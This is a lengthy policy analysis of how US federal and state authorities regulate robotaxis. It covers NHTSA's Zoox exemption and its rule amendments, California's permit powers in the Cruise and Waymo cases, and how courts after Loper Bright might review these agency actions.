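The July 2026 interim final rule lets NHTSA's administrator include vehicles manufactured before an exemption takes effect. Previously, an exemption could cover only vehicles manufactured on or after its effective date, so a company could not turn an existing test fleet into taxis under a new exemption, even if those cars were identical to the ones it was about to build.

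The rule also lets companies apply electronically instead of sending three copies. NHTSA put the rule into effect before taking comments, which carries some legal risk, and later extended the comment period from August 31 to September 30, according to ModernAction (2026).

The change spares a company in Zoox's position from scrapping or parking usable cars. If the audit goes against the Cybercab, Tesla could also ask for an exemption that covers cars it has already made, although this would not necessarily excuse it for putting them into service without one. But the rule also makes it less costly to build a noncompliant fleet before asking for permission. NHTSA can discourage that by refusing to cover the earlier vehicles, but refusing is harder when hundreds of them are already carrying passengers.

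### Removing the need to ask

NHTSA is also rewriting the standards themselves. In a CNBC interview that July, Morrison said it made no sense to require manual controls in a vehicle that no human would ever drive, according to Claims Journal's *US to Explore Allowing Driverless Cars Without Steering Wheels* (2026). The table compares the standards in Zoox's exemption with those that NHTSA had proposed or planned to amend by July 30, 2026.

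| Standard | What it assumes about the car | In Zoox's exemption | Amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101, controls and displays | A driver who can reach and see them | No | Planned |
| 102, transmission | A driver who needs to see the selected gear | No | Proposed in March |
| 103 and 104, windshield defrosting and wiping | A driver looking through the windshield | Yes | Proposed in March |
| 108, lighting | A driver who operates lights and turn signals | Yes | Planned |
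| 110, tire information | A "driver's side" on which to put the label | No | Proposed in April |
| 111, rear visibility | A driver who looks at mirrors and a display | Yes | Planned |
| 126, electronic stability control | A steering wheel to turn during the test | No | Planned |
| 135, brakes | A driver's foot on a pedal | Yes | Proposed in June |
| 201 and 208, occupant protection | Sun visors and their warning labels | Yes | Planned |
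| 205, window glazing | Windows clear enough to drive by | Yes | Not listed |

NHTSA expects that once it has finished these changes, "individual vehicle exemptions may no longer be necessary". That may be slightly optimistic for Zoox, because the agency's list leaves out the glazing standard. In June NHTSA proposed the brake amendment but did not adopt it, though some news reports have described it as already in force. NHTSA has not yet proposed several of the other changes.

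Amended standards would last longer than exemptions and treat companies more equally. Amended standards have no two-year term or production cap, and every manufacturer can use them without negotiating. Most of the changes are also easy to defend on safety grounds, since wipers don't help a car whose cameras and other sensors are outside the windshield.

However, NHTSA would lose its means of imposing conditions. A company that complied with the amended standards would not need an exemption, so it would not have to accept remote-assistant rules, monthly reports or an order to stop every car. Zoox's 2027 cars would remain bound by the terms of their exemption for life unless NHTSA lifted them, while identical cars in the same fleet built after the amendments could operate without those terms.

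### Flexible terms for a few companies

Adjustable terms suit driving software because it changes quickly. A fixed permit would either be too strict for next year's system or allow driving that this year's can't handle. Zoox's 2025 recall concerned a failure to predict the path of a car approaching slowly from the side, and a later one involved driving in heavy smoke. NHTSA can now respond to such faults by restricting where or when the cars run while the company repairs the software, which is quicker and more precise than a contested recall.

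NHTSA also intends to use the reports to help develop a national standard for ADS vehicles, according to Baker Donelson. That is a good use of a small fleet, but the evidence will come from one company with an unusual vehicle, operating in places and weather that NHTSA has approved. NHTSA will learn little from it about systems that use different sensors or drive in snow.

Private negotiation is a bigger concern. A company whose expansion depends on NHTSA's discretion has reason to stay on good terms with the officials in charge, and those officials have an interest in the success of the company they approved. Reason's *The Trump administration just named a frontrunner in the robotaxi race* (2026) criticized the grant on similar grounds. The grant lets NHTSA adjust only Zoox's own terms, although the article's subheading suggests that safety regulations would evolve along with Zoox's technology.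 Other companies can apply under the same statute, and NHTSA is already reviewing an application from Robomart for a low-speed vehicle. The first company approved still gets a head start, and later applicants cannot be sure of the same terms.

NHTSA could reduce this problem by publishing a standard set of conditions and explaining any departure from them. The Department of Transportation's trucking regulator did something similar when it opened Aurora's waiver from the roadside warning rules to other operators. NHTSA could still adjust the conditions for a vehicle's abilities, and favoritism would be easier to detect.

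They would not fix the uneven coverage, which is the more serious flaw. NHTSA supervises Zoox closely because Zoox's cars lack a steering wheel, while the much larger Waymo fleet has no comparable federal terms. NHTSA is much further along in amending the equipment standards than in adopting a test of driving competence. If it finishes the amendments first, robotaxis without manual controls will also be free of such terms, and companies will be able to build as many as they like. Until it adopted the test, NHTSA would have to rely on crash reports, investigations and recalls, and the states would decide whether a company could start operating.

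## 2011 to 2026: state permits and the power to take cars off the road

Nevada passed the first state law on self-driving cars in 2011, five years before NHTSA published its Federal Automated Vehicles Policy. Other states followed with very different rules. NHTSA has no power to approve an ordinary car before it goes on the road, so a state permit is often the only government permission a robotaxi company needs. States that issue permits can also take them away, as California did to Cruise in 2023. In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways.

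### The main state models

California has the most elaborate system. In 2012 the Legislature passed SB 1298, which let companies test self-driving cars on public roads with a driver. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issued rules for that testing in 2014 and rules for driverless cars in April 2018, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). A company needs one DMV permit to test with a driver, another to test without one, and a third to deploy its cars commercially. To carry passengers it also needs a permit from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates taxi-like services.

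Arizona began with Executive Order 2015-09, in which Governor Doug Ducey told state agencies to support self-driving tests. A second order, 2018-04, set conditions for cars with nobody inside. The company had to state in writing that the car met federal standards or had an exemption, could obey traffic law, and would reach a safe state if its system failed. Ducey signed this order on March 1, 2018, less than three weeks before Uber's test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe. This requirement would not have affected Uber, which had an operator in the seat. A later governor could have withdrawn either order without the legislature's approval, but in 2021 the legislature put a similar framework into statute through HB 2813.

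Texas, by contrast, passed a law in 2017, SB 2205, that let companies run driverless cars without applying for permission, provided the cars were registered and insured, carried a recording device and could comply with traffic law. The law also barred cities and state agencies from writing their own rules for automated driving. In 2025 the legislature passed SB 2807, which requires companies to get authorization from the Texas DMV to operate commercially without a human driver and lets the agency restrict or suspend that authorization. The requirement took effect in 2026.

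Some places still require a driver. The District of Columbia's Autonomous Vehicle Act of 2012 requires a person in the control seat who is ready to take over, and New York's 2017 testing law required a licensed person at the wheel.

| | Legal texts | What a company needs before it removes the driver |
|---|---|---|
| California | SB 1298 (2012), DMV rules of 2018 and 2026 | A DMV permit, plus a CPUC permit to carry passengers |
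| Arizona | Executive orders of 2015 and 2018, HB 2813 (2021) | A written statement that the car meets the state's conditions |
| Texas | SB 2205 (2017), SB 2807 (2025) | State authorization for commercial service, since 2026 |
| District of Columbia | Autonomous Vehicle Act of 2012 | Driverless operation not allowed |

The number of states with self-driving laws depends on which laws are counted. Around 2020 the National Conference of State Legislatures counted 29 states with legislation and 11 governors who had issued executive orders. That count is old, and it includes both full permit systems and laws on narrow matters such as trucks driving in convoys. Crash reports are a better guide to which states' rules matter most. From the start of federal reporting to June 2026, companies reported 1,352 crashes in California, 435 in Arizona, 237 in Texas and fewer than 100 in any other state.

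### California's two agencies

The DMV decides whether a car may drive, and the CPUC decides whether it may carry passengers. A company needs a DMV permit to get a CPUC permit, but the first does not guarantee the second. In August 2026, for example, CPUC staff approved Waymo's updated passenger safety plan after the DMV had approved a larger territory and a new vehicle for the company (CPUC, *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026).

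Companies apply to the CPUC by "advice letter", and others can file protests. Staff commonly suspend a letter while they review it, but this does not affect permissions the company already has, according to the CPUC's *Phase I Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Program Advice Letter Status*.

Cities can object through this process but cannot veto a permit. In January 2023 San Francisco's transportation authority asked the CPUC to reject Waymo's plan for citywide commercial service. It cited emergency calls about cars that had stopped in traffic, some for minutes, some for hours. The city believed most such stops went unreported because they happened late at night. That August the CPUC let Cruise expand to paid service around the clock and gave Waymo similar permission.

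A permit doesn't always determine when a service starts, and Waymo was more cautious about freeways than its regulators required. The CPUC cleared Waymo for paid freeway service around San Francisco and Los Angeles in early March 2024, according to Axios' *Waymo receives approval to operate on San Francisco freeways* (2024). Waymo did not offer freeway rides to the public until 20 months later, on November 12, 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025).

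### Cruise

Within days of the CPUC's August 2023 decision, Cruise's cars had blocked emergency crews, frozen at intersections and collided with a fire truck. The DMV's only formal options were to suspend or revoke a permit. It negotiated instead, and Cruise agreed to halve its fleet, according to the California State Assembly paper.

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her and stopped. Its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the robotaxi then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

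Cruise met DMV officials the next day. According to the DMV, the video Cruise showed ended at the first stop, and nobody from Cruise mentioned that the car had moved again. The DMV learned about the dragging from another government agency and received the full video on October 13. Cruise initially insisted that it had shown everything. A law firm hired by Cruise later concluded that employees had meant to play the whole video but that poor internet connections had interfered. Even on that account, the employees knew about the dragging, the most important fact about the crash, and relied on officials to notice it in the video instead of telling them.

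On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment. Its main stated reasons were that the cars were unsafe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The CPUC suspended Cruise's passenger permit the same day. Two days later Cruise stopped running driverless cars nationwide, although Texas and Arizona had not told it to.

The financial penalties came later and were small:

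- The CPUC settled with Cruise in 2024 for $112,500.
- NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty in September 2024, because Cruise's first reports under the standing order had left out the dragging.
- In November 2024 Cruise admitted to the Justice Department that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. It agreed to pay $500,000 and entered a deferred prosecution agreement.

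The total was about $2.1 million, while General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise. GM ended its funding of the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing the time and money needed to expand in a competitive market. It kept the technology for Super Cruise, the driver-assistance system in its ordinary cars.

California's suspension did far more damage to Cruise than the fines, though it was not the only cause of the company's end. Cruise never regained its California driverless permits. It lost its main market for more than a year, while Waymo kept growing there and GM kept paying Cruise's costs.

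### California's rules of April 2026

The Cruise case showed that the DMV lacked options between taking no formal action and shutting a company down. By June 2026 it had suspended or revoked the permits of only two developers, Cruise and Pony.ai. A Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a sign in October 2021 after its driving system shut itself off.

New DMV rules took effect on April 28, 2026, about 20 months after the first draft. The agency can now reduce a company's fleet, area or hours, bar its cars from certain types of road or weather, or require a person in the car. These restrictions resemble the voluntary cuts the DMV had to negotiate with Cruise. A company can ask the DMV to lift a restriction by submitting data on how it has fixed the problem.

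The rules also set minimum test distances. A company must drive an ordinary passenger car 50,000 miles, or a low-speed vehicle 10,000 miles, with a test driver before it can get a driverless permit. Heavy trucks, which California previously excluded, need 500,000 miles with a driver and another 500,000 without one before deployment, though only 100,000 miles of each must be in California. The Teamsters have sued the state for admitting these trucks.

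Testing for the 50,000-mile minimum will expose frequent, obvious faults but reveal little about rare ones. Waymo drove more than 1,200 times that distance in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025 and was still finding serious problems a year later.

The new reporting rules are more useful than the disengagement reports they replaced. Companies must now report total mileage, certain system failures, and every time a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and a human has to move it. For each stop, they must say how long it lasted and whether the car blocked emergency crews or railway tracks. The DMV previously learned of these stops from social media and the news.

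Test vehicles, but not deployed robotaxis, must also report hard braking on faster roads. These reports can reveal cars that brake too sharply even when nobody hits them from behind.

California also requires every permit holder to file crash reports in the federal format, and that requirement will continue even if NHTSA lets its standing order expire in 2028. In that case, most of the information will still reach a regulator, because California has had more reported crashes than all other states with large fleets combined. The public and other states would benefit only if the DMV published or shared the information.

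AB 1777, a 2024 response to complaints from San Francisco's emergency services, created a separate set of duties. Companies must answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, and officials can order a fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. Sierra Daily News reported that a company that ignores such an order risks having its permit restricted or suspended.

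Police can also issue a notice for a driverless car's traffic violation, since there is no driver to ticket. The company must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer thought the driving was dangerous. The DMV can then request video and data from the car.

### Waymo's cars in freeway work zones

Waymo's freeway trouble began in Phoenix, where its cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones six times on April 11 and 19, 2026, according to the *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that Waymo filed with NHTSA. Waymo's internal safety committee restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how the fleet received information about closures and responded to them.

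Then, on May 18, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. The software had either failed to recognize the work zone or put too much weight on avoiding other hazards. The next day Waymo restricted freeway driving again, and on June 8 it decided to recall 3,871 driving systems. It began installing new software on June 16 and started returning to freeways on June 25. Public freeway rides resumed later in the summer, first in Phoenix, with Miami, Los Angeles and the Bay Area to follow, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*.

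The repair did not solve the problem. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported eight more closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6, and another three on November 9. On November 5, three cars entered an active closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo in San Francisco tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) described video of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

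On November 11 the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. The Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) quotes a DMV spokesperson as saying the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* reports that the DMV also said the November incidents had followed "prior restrictions and corrective actions" after May 18. Waymo's recall report describes the May restriction as the company's own decision.

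The order applies to both of Waymo's driverless permits, for testing and for deployment, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). It does not restrict driving on city streets. Paoletto (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that Waymo still planned to test on freeways with a trained specialist in the car.

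The order became public on November 17. Waymo said the same day that it had also restricted freeway driving in its other markets. It had offered freeway trips in five areas, and three of them (Phoenix, Miami and Austin) were at least partly outside the DMV's authority (Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

Waymo filed two federal recalls on November 19. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the company was still working on a remedy. The other concerned intersections where police or emergency workers direct traffic by hand, and Waymo had finished a software update for this problem on November 6, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Each recall appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles.

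California's order still appears to be in force in early December 2026. The DMV has said the order will remain until Waymo shows that its corrective action works, but has given no timetable. On November 30, Rivers reported that the freeway recall still had no fix beyond keeping the cars off freeways.

### The two cases compared

| | Cruise, 2023 | Waymo, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | One crash with a serious injury | Repeated entries into closed lanes, with no reported collisions or injuries |
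| Time to the order | 22 days after the crash | 6 days after the Burlingame incident |
| Evidence | Video that the DMV obtained 11 days after the crash | A series of incidents after an earlier fix, one of them in a widely shared video |
| Stated grounds | Unsafe vehicles and misrepresentation | Imminent hazard to public safety |
| What the DMV stopped | All driverless operation | Driverless operation on freeways |
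| Effect in other states | Cruise stopped all its driverless cars | Waymo stopped driverless freeway trips |
| Outcome | Cruise never regained the permits | City service continues, freeway ban in force |

The DMV acted on Waymo before anyone was hurt. The April rules probably made that easier by letting the agency exclude a type of road, which it did. Under the old rules, it would have had to either suspend the country's largest robotaxi service over a fault on freeways or ask Waymo to stop voluntarily.

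The six days are less impressive if the count starts on May 18, almost six months before the order. It was reasonable at first to let Waymo stop, find the cause and update its software. But the recall report describes only internal reviews before the cars returned to the freeways, and the federal recall process did not require Waymo to prove to NHTSA that the new software worked. Under the November order, by contrast, Waymo has to convince the DMV before it can resume.

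NHTSA ran into the same weakness in another Waymo recall. In November it opened an inquiry into whether a software update had stopped the robotaxis from passing school buses with flashing red lights. Claims Journal reported that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the update.

The DMV handled publicity worse in 2026 than when it suspended Cruise. It announced that suspension the same day, but the public learned of the Waymo order six days after it was issued. Riders and road crews in other states had a strong interest in knowing that a regulator had found an imminent hazard.

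### Whether one state can set national practice

California's authority ends at the state line, yet both companies stopped elsewhere too, most likely because the cars in a fleet share software. A fault found in Burlingame probably exists in Phoenix as well. If Waymo had kept its cars on Arizona freeways and one had hit a road worker, a jury there could have heard that California had already called the practice an imminent hazard. Waymo also had a federal duty to report safety defects, and California's finding made it hard to argue that no defect existed.

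California's size gives it unusual leverage. Waymo was providing more than a million passenger trips a month there by September 2025. If a state with 50 robotaxis issued the same order, a company might leave.

The order's effect outside California also depends on Waymo's consent. The company could return to freeways in Phoenix or Austin before California lifts the order, unless Arizona, Texas or NHTSA intervened. It restarted public freeway rides in Phoenix first, in the summer.

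California has had much less influence over which companies may start driving in other states. In December 2016 it revoked the registrations of Uber's test cars after the company refused to apply for a permit. Uber moved the cars to Arizona, which welcomed them, and the fatal Tempe crash followed 15 months later. Other factors caused that crash, but the episode shows that a strict entry rule can lead a company to test in a more lenient state. Tesla's more recent decision to launch its Cybercab service in Austin also shows that a company can begin outside California.

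So a large state like California can push companies to respond nationally to a fault that has already appeared, but it cannot make them meet its entry requirements in Texas or Arizona. People in those states also have no say in which restrictions California imposes or when it lifts them.

### The District of Columbia's bill

Councilmember Charles Allen proposed to replace the District's ban on driverless operation with commercial permits. The bill would have capped the number of vehicles and taxed the miles they drove. The revenue would have gone to a fund for workers and to the regional transit authority, according to the Eno Center for Transportation.

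At a hearing in July 2026, companies generally supported the bill but objected to the cap and the tax. Uber and Lyft wanted it to say explicitly that driverless cars could operate on their networks, which Waymo and Tesla considered unnecessary. Disabled residents were divided. Some said human drivers refuse passengers with guide dogs, while others feared robotaxis would also be inaccessible unless the law required them to be accessible. Allen saw an advantage in learning from cities that had gone first.

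The bill stalled in November amid questions about lost jobs and public safety. Collins (2026) reported that it had failed in the headline of *Amid Questions About Workforce Development, Autonomous Vehicle Legislation Fails in Committee*, but described a delayed vote in the summary. Pending bills lapse when the council period ends at the turn of the year, so supporters will almost certainly have to reintroduce it.

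Companies can keep expanding under existing law if Congress passes nothing. Deadlock in the Council helps their opponents instead, because the requirement for a driver remains and companies have to make concessions to enter the market. That helps explain why companies were willing to support a bill with a cap and a tax they disliked.

### The argument over the patchwork

The industry's case against differing state rules is strongest for trucks. A driverless truck going from Dallas to Los Angeles crosses at least three states with different permit systems. In California, its developer needs a million test miles, and the truck must generally stay off local roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less unless those roads are on a direct route to a freight facility or another permitted stop. A company may have to satisfy several agencies about the same software, and a state in the middle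 of a route can block the whole trip.

Duplicate paperwork is also a fair complaint, although California's use of the federal crash format shows that states can reduce it. Companies also argue that caps and taxes like those proposed in Washington would hold back a useful service. The federal preemption bills are meant to address these complaints.

The patchwork has been less of an obstacle for robotaxis than this suggests. Waymo runs local services in about 15 metropolitan areas, and it would have to adapt each one to the area's streets, weather and traffic laws even if every state used the same permit.

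States and cities reply that they are the first to deal with the failures. During a power outage in San Francisco in December 2025, traffic signals went dark and Waymo cars stopped in the road. There was more trouble on July 4, 2026. Later that month Mayor Daniel Lurie, who had promoted Waymo's growth, backed Representative Kevin Mullin's bill for federal standards on emergency crews, according to *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026). His support suggests that cities can accept national rules if they address the problems on city streets.

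The best argument for keeping state permits is that no federal permit exists to replace them. NHTSA can restrict Zoox through the terms of its exemption, but it has no such agreement with Waymo. If a federal law had removed California's power to regulate how a driving system performs, the state might have had to fight in court to keep Waymo's cars out of work zones, or wait for NHTSA to act through a recall. A national permit with a similar power to restrict operations would answer much of the industry's complaint without creating that gap.

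## After June 2024: how far courts would let agency orders stand

Companies have filed NHTSA's crash reports, accepted its exemption terms and recalled driving software without making a court decide whether the agency could require any of it. Any claim about whether these requirements would hold up in court is therefore a prediction, based on the wording of the Safety Act and on how federal courts have read such statutes since June 2024.

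### What *Loper Bright* changed

For 40 years, courts followed a 1984 case, *Chevron*, when they reviewed an agency's reading of a statute it administered. A judge first asked whether Congress had directly answered the question. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the judge had to accept any permissible reading by the agency, even one the judge thought was wrong.

*Loper Bright* began as a challenge to a federal rule that made some Atlantic herring boats pay up to $710 a day for the observers they had to carry. The fisheries statute expressly made three other groups pay for observers but did not mention these boats. Two appeals courts deferred to the agency and upheld the rule. On June 28, 2024, the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* by six votes to two and sent the case back, according to SCOTUSblog's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*.

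The Supreme Court relied on the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 law on how federal agencies make decisions and how courts review them. The APA requires courts to decide "all relevant questions of law". The majority reasoned that every statute has a single best meaning, and that an agency may not adopt any other. It considered deference least appropriate on questions about the extent of the agency's own power.

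The Supreme Court had not deferred to an agency under *Chevron* since 2016, so the doctrine's end in June 2024 was less sudden than it looks. But lower courts still had to defer until then, which would have helped NHTSA in any close case about the Safety Act.

### What it left alone

Courts still defer to agencies on facts and policy. Under the APA, a judge overturns a policy choice only if it is arbitrary, capricious or an abuse of discretion. If NHTSA finds that a robotaxi is safe without mirrors, the judge checks whether the agency reasoned from evidence, but the judge does not repeat the safety analysis.

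Congress can also give an agency discretion explicitly. Some statutes tell the agency to define a term, and others use flexible words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". A court then decides where the discretion ends and whether the agency used it rationally. One of the majority's examples was a nuclear safety law that requires companies to report defects that could create a "substantial safety hazard", as the regulator defines it. The Safety Act does not give NHTSA the same power to define "defect", so courts would decide what the word means. But Congress did let the agency set exemption terms that it "considers appropriate".

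An agency's expertise can still persuade a judge, especially if its reasoning is thorough and its position has stayed the same. NHTSA has cited the same power for its standing order since 2021, under two administrations. It would have more trouble persuading a judge with its statements on test procedures, which changed between the 2016 Google letter and the 2020 notice.

*Loper Bright* concerned statutes, and under *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019) courts may still defer to an agency's reading of its own regulation if the text is truly ambiguous. Tesla's dispute with NHTSA over the Cybercab is mostly about regulations, including the rule that a foot control must work the brakes. NHTSA may not need deference on that rule, because "foot control" is hardly ambiguous.

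### Major questions, late suits and penalties

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it claims a power of great economic and political significance. The Supreme Court used the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) to reject a plan for shifting electricity generation away from coal. A demand for crash reports is much too modest to trigger it. A rule that no driverless car could operate without NHTSA's approval would probably trigger it, because Congress built the Safety Act around manufacturers certifying their own vehicles.

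Three days after *Loper Bright*, the Court decided *Corner Post*, a case about a truck stop that opened years after the debit-card rule it wanted to challenge. Most suits against federal agencies have a six-year deadline. The justices ruled that the six years start when the agency's action injures the plaintiff, so a new company can challenge an old rule.

Safety standards have a much shorter deadline. The U.S. Code's *Judicial review of standards* gives a person harmed by a new standard 59 days after it is issued to petition a federal appeals court. A robotaxi startup therefore could not use *Corner Post* to reopen the brake standard. It could probably still dispute NHTSA's reading of the statute if the agency sued it, because *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2025) held that trial courts in enforcement cases must generally interpret the statute themselves.

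The 59-day limit does not cover the standing order or exemptions, but *Corner Post* adds little risk for them. NHTSA replaced each earlier version of the order in under three years, and an exemption like Zoox's lasts two years, so both change or expire well within six years. The ruling matters more for permanent regulations, such as the one on how companies apply for exemptions.

*Jarkesy*, also from June 2024, gives a defendant the right to a jury when the Securities and Exchange Commission seeks civil penalties for fraud. The Commission had used in-house judges. NHTSA would face the same objection if it tried to impose a disputed fine without going to court, particularly for a false report, which resembles fraud more than a late one does. So far it has mostly avoided the problem by settling, as it did with Cruise. It can also ask a court to order a company to hand over missing reports,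 and under the U.S. Code's *Inspections, investigations, and records*, the court can hold the company in contempt if it disobeys.

### The standing order

NHTSA based both the 2021 and 2025 versions of the order on its explicit statutory power to make "any person" file reports "by general or special order". The Federal Trade Commission has a similarly worded power, and in *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950) the Supreme Court upheld its use to demand reports from companies. NHTSA's own regulation, *General or special orders* in the Code of Federal Regulations, refers to "periodic or special reports", which fits a continuing duty to report.

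A company's best textual argument comes from another part of the same section. In 2000 Congress told NHTSA to write rules requiring manufacturers to file early warning reports on deaths, serious injuries and other signs of defects. To protect the companies, Congress said the rules could not be unduly burdensome or demand records that a manufacturer did not have, and it limited what NHTSA could publish. A company could argue that Congress wanted industry-wide reporting to go through rulemaking, with those protections, and that NHTSA got around them by issuing an order. The owners of the herring boats made a similar argument from what Congress had said about other fisheries.

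The argument would probably fail. Nothing in the early warning provision makes it the only route, and it covers manufacturers, while the general power covers "any person". NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* (2026) also ties the order to a core duty under the Safety Act, checking whether companies find and recall defective vehicles and equipment.

A court might narrow the order slightly. The order covers prototypes, although the Safety Act mostly deals with vehicles manufactured for use or sale. It also defines "notice" of a crash more broadly than the early warning regulations do. A court would not defer to NHTSA on whether the statute allows either step, but if the agency lost on one of them, most of the order would remain in place.

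A procedural challenge is more promising. The order binds more than 100 companies for years at a time, so a company could argue that it is effectively a rule and that NHTSA had to take public comments before issuing it. NHTSA would answer that Congress authorized general orders by name. *Loper Bright* has little bearing on this dispute, and the agency could end it by finishing the permanent rule it has promised.

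### Why nobody has sued over the order

No company is publicly known to have challenged the standing order in court since 2021, although the industry disliked it from the start. The Self-Driving Coalition, a trade group, objected that NHTSA should distinguish its members' vehicles from driver-assistance systems like Tesla's. But it said it hoped to restart "constructive conversations" with the agency, according to FreightWaves' *Questioning new federal crash data requirements*.

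Lobbying worked, and a lawsuit could have taken longer and achieved less. *Trump Transition Team Recommends Nixing Car Crash Reporting Rule* (Ionescu, 2024) described strong opposition to the order from Tesla and other carmakers. Four months later, NHTSA kept the order but dropped many of the reports that companies had found most burdensome.

The order is also cheap to obey. NHTSA estimates that it costs the average company roughly $22,000 a year. A company that sued would be opposing the agency that decides on its exemptions and recalls, and it would look as if it had crashes to hide. If it won, NHTSA could replace the order with a regulation with no expiry date, and states could demand their own reports.

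*Loper Bright* added another reason for caution. Under *Chevron*, an agency could later change a reading that a court had upheld as permissible. Now a court that sided with NHTSA would be deciding the statute's best meaning, and any later administration could rely on that ruling to demand more.

A legal challenge is most likely when NHTSA tries to penalize a company. In August 2025, NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla for reporting many crashes several months late (NHTSA 2025). The explanation on record was a fault in Tesla's data collection, which Tesla said it had fixed. A company facing a large fine for such delays would have more reason to challenge the order itself. If the reports were due while the order's paperwork approval had lapsed in 2026, the company would also have a simpler defense under the Paperwork Reduction Act.

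### Guidance that binds nobody

Courts generally review only final agency actions that have legal consequences. Voluntary guidance has almost none, because vehicle safety guidelines are not binding under the U.S. Code (2023). A company that ignores the 2017 self-assessment guidance has nothing to challenge, and a safety group that thinks the guidance is too weak can't easily sue to strengthen it.

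The risk would rise if NHTSA began treating advice as law. If it fined a company solely for ignoring its July 2026 letter on emergency crews, the company should win in court, because the Code also forbids enforcement based only on guidelines.

### Exemptions and the "public interest"

The text of the Safety Act strongly supports an exemption such as Zoox's. The Act, as reproduced by NHTSA, requires a "public interest" finding but allows any terms the Secretary "considers appropriate". *Loper Bright* cited "appropriate" as an example of a word that gives an agency flexibility. Limits on driving in certain weather or on children riding alone are unusual terms for a vehicle exemption, but they are obviously related to safety.

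Zoox has little reason to challenge terms it accepted in order to charge fares. A union, a safety group or a competitor is a more likely plaintiff, though each would first have to show that the exemption harmed it.

Such a plaintiff could attack a weak point in the safety finding. NHTSA based the finding mainly on the car's physical equipment, but it also says that driving software is equipment, so a judge could ask how NHTSA assessed the car's overall safety without establishing how well it drives. NHTSA could reply that it addressed that uncertainty through monthly reports and its power to stop the fleet. A court would review this reasoning deferentially, so NHTSA would probably win if it had explained itself well.

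Operational Authorizations raise a newer problem, because NHTSA's guidance lets the agency change them without the public comment that an exemption requires. A small change to operating hours should survive a court challenge. But if NHTSA let a company expand from one city to a dozen, opponents could argue that the agency had in effect granted a new exemption without public comment.

### The interim rule on cars already built

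The July 2026 interim rule, which lets exemptions cover vehicles built before the exemption takes effect, is more vulnerable in court than the exemptions themselves. Its substance looks sound, though, because the statute lets NHTSA exempt "motor vehicles" and does not specify when they must be built.

The rule's weakness is that NHTSA put it into effect before taking comments. The APA allows this for "good cause", such as an emergency, but courts tend to read the exception narrowly. It is hard to see what emergency required robotaxi companies to use their existing test cars immediately. *Chevron* would not have helped NHTSA either, because the Supreme Court had already refused to defer to rules that agencies issued through defective procedures.

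NHTSA can largely fix the problem by answering the comments and issuing a final rule. Until then, a court could set the interim rule aside, which would remove the basis for exemptions for earlier vehicles. The agency seems willing to take this kind of risk when relaxing a requirement, and companies rarely sue over relief they asked for. In April 2026, it also used an interim rule to delay new seat belt warning requirements until September 2028, as Covington reported.

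### Recalls of driving software

NHTSA has strong legal authority to recall driving software. A robotaxi that repeatedly enters closed freeway lanes fits the Safety Act's broad definitions of equipment and defect, even without *Chevron* deference.

Proving that a defect exists is harder. If a manufacturer refuses a recall and the case goes to trial, the government has to convince a federal judge. It failed to prove a braking defect in General Motors' X-cars and lost that case on appeal in 1988. Driving software changes every few weeks, so a company could argue that NHTSA's evidence concerned a version no longer on the road.

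To enforce a standard, NHTSA must also have told companies clearly what it requires. In 1998 a federal appeals court refused to make Chrysler recall cars for failing a seat belt anchorage test, because the agency had not given fair notice of how it would set up the test equipment. NHTSA updated that standard's test procedures in September 2024, which Covington attributes to an adverse court ruling.

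The recall process suits cars that a company has sold, but Waymo operates its own robotaxi fleet, so notifying the owner achieves little. An order to stop driving until the repair works would matter more. The recall section does not expressly provide for such an order, and whether NHTSA could issue one is untested. NHTSA can ask a court to stop violations of the Safety Act, but California's permit power is much more direct.

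### A future test of driving competence

Congress told NHTSA to set vehicle safety standards, and a standard for driving software would regulate how equipment performs. Opponents could argue under the major questions doctrine that a 1966 law about cars does not authorize a federal driving test when states have always licensed drivers. That argument would be much stronger against a federal license than against a test of whether a car stops for a school bus.

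The greater danger comes from the requirement that a standard be practicable and objective. In *Chrysler v. Department of Transportation* (1972), a federal appeals court accepted that NHTSA could require technology still in development. But it rejected part of an air bag standard because the test dummy's specifications were too loose to give repeatable results. The court wanted compliance measured by instruments rather than judged by people, so a test scored by an examiner, like a human driving test, would not qualify.

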